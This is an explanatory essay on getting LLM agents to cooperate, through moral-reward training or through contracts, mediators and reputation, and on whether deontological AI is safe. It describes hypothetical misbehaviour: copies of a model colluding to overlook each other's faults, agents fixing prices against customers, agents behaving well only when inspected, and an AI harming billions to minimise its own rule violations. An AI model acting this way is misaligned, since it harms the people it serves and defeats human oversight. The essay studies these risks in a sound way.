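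In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model with the moral rewards from their earlier work on small learning agents. The model, Gemma2-2b-it, has two billion parameters and is small enough to run on individual devices. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the payoffs and both players' last moves, but called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply rely on descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma in its training data.

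The table shows the four rewards and the behaviour that Tennant and colleagues (2025) observed when the partner played tit-for-tat.

| Reward | What the model earned in each round | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Game | its own points | defect |
| "Deontological" | −ξ for defecting on a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | cooperate generally, and almost never defect on a cooperator |
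| Utilitarian | both players' points added together | cooperate with its partner |
| Game plus "deontological" | its own points, minus ξ for the same offence | cooperate half the time, but avoid defecting on a cooperator |

The prompt also included a question about which action would bring the model the highest score. The "deontological" and utilitarian models learned to cooperate despite this instruction to maximize points. Most recent models don't cooperate under such an instruction in a one-shot game. But the trained models learned this on the same prompt that contained the instruction, so they might still defect when a user states a selfish goal in other words or in another setting.

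The model with the mixed reward defected half the time, but almost always against a partner that had just defected. It played much like tit-for-tat, in which a single mistake can lead to long cycles of retaliation. The penalty keeps an agent from starting such a cycle but doesn't reward it for ending one.

When two models trained against each other, the results were similar, though the utilitarian and mixed models defected slightly more. Tennant and colleagues also rewarded some models for their own points for 500 episodes, then gave them a moral reward for another 500. These models only partly lost their selfish habits during training, but in later tests they played much like models that had received moral rewards from the start. A developer may therefore be able to add a rule to a model that has already learned to defect.

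### Rules outside the training game

A moral rule learned in one game is of little use if it doesn't work in others. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other two-player games and report that some of the moral strategies carried over to several of them. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the models had learned a general principle. Tennant and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to specify the reward for each environment. This is easy with a payoff table but much harder when two agents negotiate a delivery by email and could betray each other in many ways.

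An and Du tried to teach a model a general ethic through individual dilemmas instead of games. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the model must decide whether to kill him. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled the choice each ethic would make. Here, a utilitarian would kill the soldier and a deontologist would refuse. An and Du trained a model with four billion parameters on 119 dilemmas where the two ethics disagreed, rewarding it for giving the chosen ethic's answer and for using that ethic's vocabulary. They then tested it on 50 new ones.

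An and Du's score compares how well the answers fit utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the three scores add up to 1. Training in utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score from 0.21 to 0.96. Training in deontology raised the deontological score from 0.21 to 0.66 halfway through, after which it fell. Training in virtue ethics did not improve the virtue ethics score. An and Du report each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point, which makes the results look better, especially for deontology. The models also learned Claude's interpretation of each ethic, and none of the dilemmas tested whether they would cooperate with another agent.

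Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on example choices instead of rewards. To produce the examples, they assumed fixed beliefs about how the other player behaves in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and calculated what a selfish agent and *homo moralis* would each do. This method lets a designer choose the degree of morality, κ, instead of inferring it afterwards, though κ still has to be high enough for the game.

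Developers can also write rules in words. In their presentation of the study, Tennant and colleagues group model specifications (documents that describe how a model should behave) with other rules people write in advance. They warn that such rules may contradict each other and may not extend well to new cases.

Conflicting duties may also explain some of the instability that Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, found in three small open models. They described four dilemmas and varied the question after each one to suggest an ethic without naming it. They translated the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions. When the questions appealed to duties, 25% of answer pairs conflicted, compared with 22% when they appealed to outcomes.

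Nokhiz and colleagues' headline figure of 78% comes from a single dilemma, in which a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child says he is at the shops. One version of the question describes this lie as a breach of the universal duty to tell the truth, while another presents telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her. A model that answers the two versions differently may be responding to two different duties without contradicting itself. In the worked example, both answers described the lie as possibly compassionate but conflicted over what the final judgment depended on. The result should still worry anyone who has to rely on an agent that follows moral rules, because if its duties have no settled order, a user may be able to get it to break a promise just by describing the breach as protecting somebody.

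Adversarial prompts, which deliberately put pressure on a model, are a harder test. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that moral training made models more resistant to these prompts, though not fully, and made the largest model somewhat less accurate on moral questions.

### Four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues change what the agents can do without changing their motives. They compare four mechanisms, two of which, repetition and reputation, rely on memory. Under reputation, unlike repetition, partners change after every round, but each player sees how its new partner has treated others. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Without that information, a player can't tell whether its new partner defected to exploit a cooperator or to punish a defector.

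A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose A and B agree that whoever defects pays the other 1.5. Against a cooperator, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant, so it has the same effect as a moral penalty *p* above 1. But both sides have to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each player can commit to alone will not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

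A mediator is a third party that chooses on behalf of any player that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. The mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. This makes cooperation conditional, much as readable code does for programs. With the payoffs in the table, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting if B delegates, and 1 either way if B defects. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and no payments are needed.

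Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can work in theory. If a set of actions would give every player more than any given Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that yields those higher payoffs, backed by threats that the players would want to carry out. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also need a high enough probability that play continues. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, as with the folk theorem.

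### How six models used them

The experiment covered four games: the game in the payoff table used here, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it also takes $2 from the other, so each wants to undercut the other until both name $2.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told all six to maximize their own points. For contracts and mediation, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and they decided whether to use the winning design. For repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

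The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | no simulation |
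| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | no simulation |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population. Contracts did better than mediation largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and the gap vanished once selection had reduced the numbers of these two models. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players could recognize it and vote for it.

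The models cooperated much less when partners changed every round. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis often started by defecting. When they could see partners' reputations, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They cooperated slightly less when given the fuller record that the theorem requires, perhaps because they handled the extra information poorly. These results are discouraging for dealings among strangers, where reputation would be most useful.

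When models competed on payoff, selection lowered cooperation if there was no mechanism but raised it almost to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts. However, the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, so it could not produce a new agent built to find loopholes. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

A good total payoff can also be unevenly divided. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 in the equal mix, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games.

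### Who has to take part

Tewolde and colleagues object that moral training relies on well-meaning users or developers, but it doesn't need all of them to be well-meaning. Two agents with a cooperative rule benefit from meeting each other whatever the rest of the population does, and one large developer can give the same rule to many agents. But a developer that leaves the rule out can sell an agent that earns more against cooperators. A user can also try to override the rule with a selfish goal, and such a goal was enough to stop some models from contributing when contributions could achieve nothing. Moral training is therefore weakest where owners compete on what their agents earn, while a mechanism gives even those owners a reason to take part.

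Mechanisms such as contracts also need a way to enforce payment. In the experiment, the game's scoring made every payment automatically, so no agent could sign a contract and then refuse to pay. Outside an experiment, someone has to collect the payments. If nobody can, the contract is only a promise, and a selfish agent will break it when breaking it is to the agent's advantage.

Contracts also depend on detecting breaches. Like the deposits that Ord suggests for moral traders, the payment has to be larger when breaches are detected less often, and no payment is large enough if they are never detected. A may also cheat in a way the terms don't cover, for example by providing the promised hour of computing time on a machine it knows is faulty. A mediator avoids part of this problem because it performs the delegated act itself and doesn't have to detect what A did, but it can't control what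 A or its owner does elsewhere.

A moral rule is most useful when no one can observe what an agent does, but that is also when it is hardest to confirm that the agent follows the rule. An agent that behaves well whenever an inspector can see it may be following a rule or avoiding a penalty.

### Whether deontological AI would be safe

A rule that makes an agent a reliable partner might still make a very capable AI dangerous. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) separates moral alignment (acting on plausible moral rules) from safety (not unduly harming people), and argues that an AI can have either without the other. Where they conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, he would put safety first, because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction, and because they will never be certain that a system has learned the correct morality.

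He mainly argues against the view that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill showed how this reasonable-sounding view can lead to paralysis. Many everyday acts slightly change when later children are conceived, and so which people come to exist. Someone who acts therefore helps cause any harms those people suffer or inflict. The acts also cause benefits, but on this view benefits justify harms only if they are vastly greater. Someone who does nothing merely allows harm, which many deontologists consider less serious. It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible. Related arguments imply that it is wrong to have children.

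An AI that accepted such reasoning might refuse to act, though D'Alessandro expects its owners would then replace it. Most deontologists also hold that an agent may not do wrong to prevent other people's wrongs, so the AI would not be permitted to wipe out humanity to stop people from having children. He sees a greater danger in how the AI might treat its own future acts. Suppose it expects people to use it to create an enormous number of new minds, and considers this a grave wrong. If its rule is to minimize its own wrongs, it may prefer disabling about 10¹⁰ people now to helping create 10²³ or more beings later.

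The argument depends on reading the rule as telling the AI to minimize its own violations. A plain constraint forbids the AI to kill now, whatever it expects to do later, just as a constraint against breaking promises forbids breaking one today in order to break fewer next week. D'Alessandro replies that the minimizing reading has prominent defenders. Training might also instil it by accident. An agent that learns to keep its total penalties low over many rounds has acquired the aim of minimizing its own violations, as the small "deontological" learners did when they sought out defectors as partners.

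D'Alessandro himself accepts Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument. Unruh argues that if an act isn't expected to raise anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Ordinary acts then become permissible again. This protects people only if the AI has learned the qualified principle rather than the simpler one people usually state.

Another reply is to add safety rules that override the moral ones, such as never killing anyone. D'Alessandro answers that almost every act carries a tiny risk of death, so a ban on all such risks would leave the AI unable to do anything. A ban on risks above a set level avoids this, but it gives the AI no way to judge which of two forbidden acts is worse when it must choose one. This is a fair objection to the claim that safety rules easily solve the problem, though imperfect limits could still reduce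 the danger.

D'Alessandro's case is weaker against narrow rules. A morally aligned AI, as he defines it, can judge almost any act it might perform. But an agent that trades computing time needs only a few rules about promises, honesty and fair dealing, and these don't imply anything about whether humanity should continue. He allows that moral rules may suit systems with limited tasks.

### When agents cooperate against other people

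Cooperation among agents can also harm the people they are supposed to serve. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion, in which agents cooperate while ignoring what others lose. Suppose A and B set prices for two rival shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Each shop earns 2 instead of 1, but customers lose more than the shops gain. Repetition, contracts and mediators would stabilize this arrangement as well as any other, because they depend only on the players' payoffs.

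Many moral rules would also stabilize collusion between the shops. An unconditional cooperator keeps its prices high, and a reciprocator does the same as long as its partner does. So does a universalizing agent, if it takes "everyone in the same position" to mean only the shops. To prevent collusion, a rule has to protect people outside the agreement, for example by forbidding agents to fix prices or to hide their agreements from their owners. Changing the game can also help, if courts refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts and regulators fine the shops.

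Similarity adds a risk when one AI checks another's work. Several models cooperated with partners they believed to be similar, and a developer may well use a copy of a model to review its work. If the two copies treat overlooking each other's faults as cooperation, they harm the developer. An overseer should cooperate with the people who rely on its review rather than with the model it reviews.

### Matching the approach to the conditions

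The better approach depends mainly on what people can observe and enforce.

| Condition | Changing the game | Giving agents rules |
|---|---|---|
| People can see breaches and enforce payments | A contract works even between selfish agents | Rules cover what the contract leaves out |
| People can see breaches but can't enforce payments | Repetition works if the same partners expect to meet again | A rule of keeping promises helps most in the last round |
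| Nobody can see breaches | Only a mediator that performs the act itself helps | A constraint helps if it holds when nobody is watching |
| The agents are strangers | Contracts and mediators work better than reputation | Each agent needs evidence of the other's rule |
| The agents are copies of one model | A mediator or readable code can confirm what each will do | One round of training gives all of them the same rule |

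A designer can also combine the two. Suppose an agent has a moral penalty *p* for defecting and faces a payment *f* that someone collects with probability *m*. In the payoff table, it cooperates when

*p* + *mf* > 1.

If a quarter of breaches come to light, keeping a selfish agent cooperative takes a payment above 4, while an agent with a *p* of 0.6 needs only 1.6. The rule reduces the payment needed, and the payment makes up for a rule that would be too weak alone. But if the reward for defecting on a cooperator rises from 3 to 30, the same agent needs a payment of nearly 110. A designer who relies on a modest *p* therefore has to know how large the temptations can get, and should limit them where possible, for example by splitting one large exchange into many small ones.

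Copies are easier to test, since one set of tests covers every agent that runs the same model with the same instructions. But copies also share faults. If a certain phrasing persuades one copy that its promise no longer counts, it will probably persuade the others, and many agents may defect at once.
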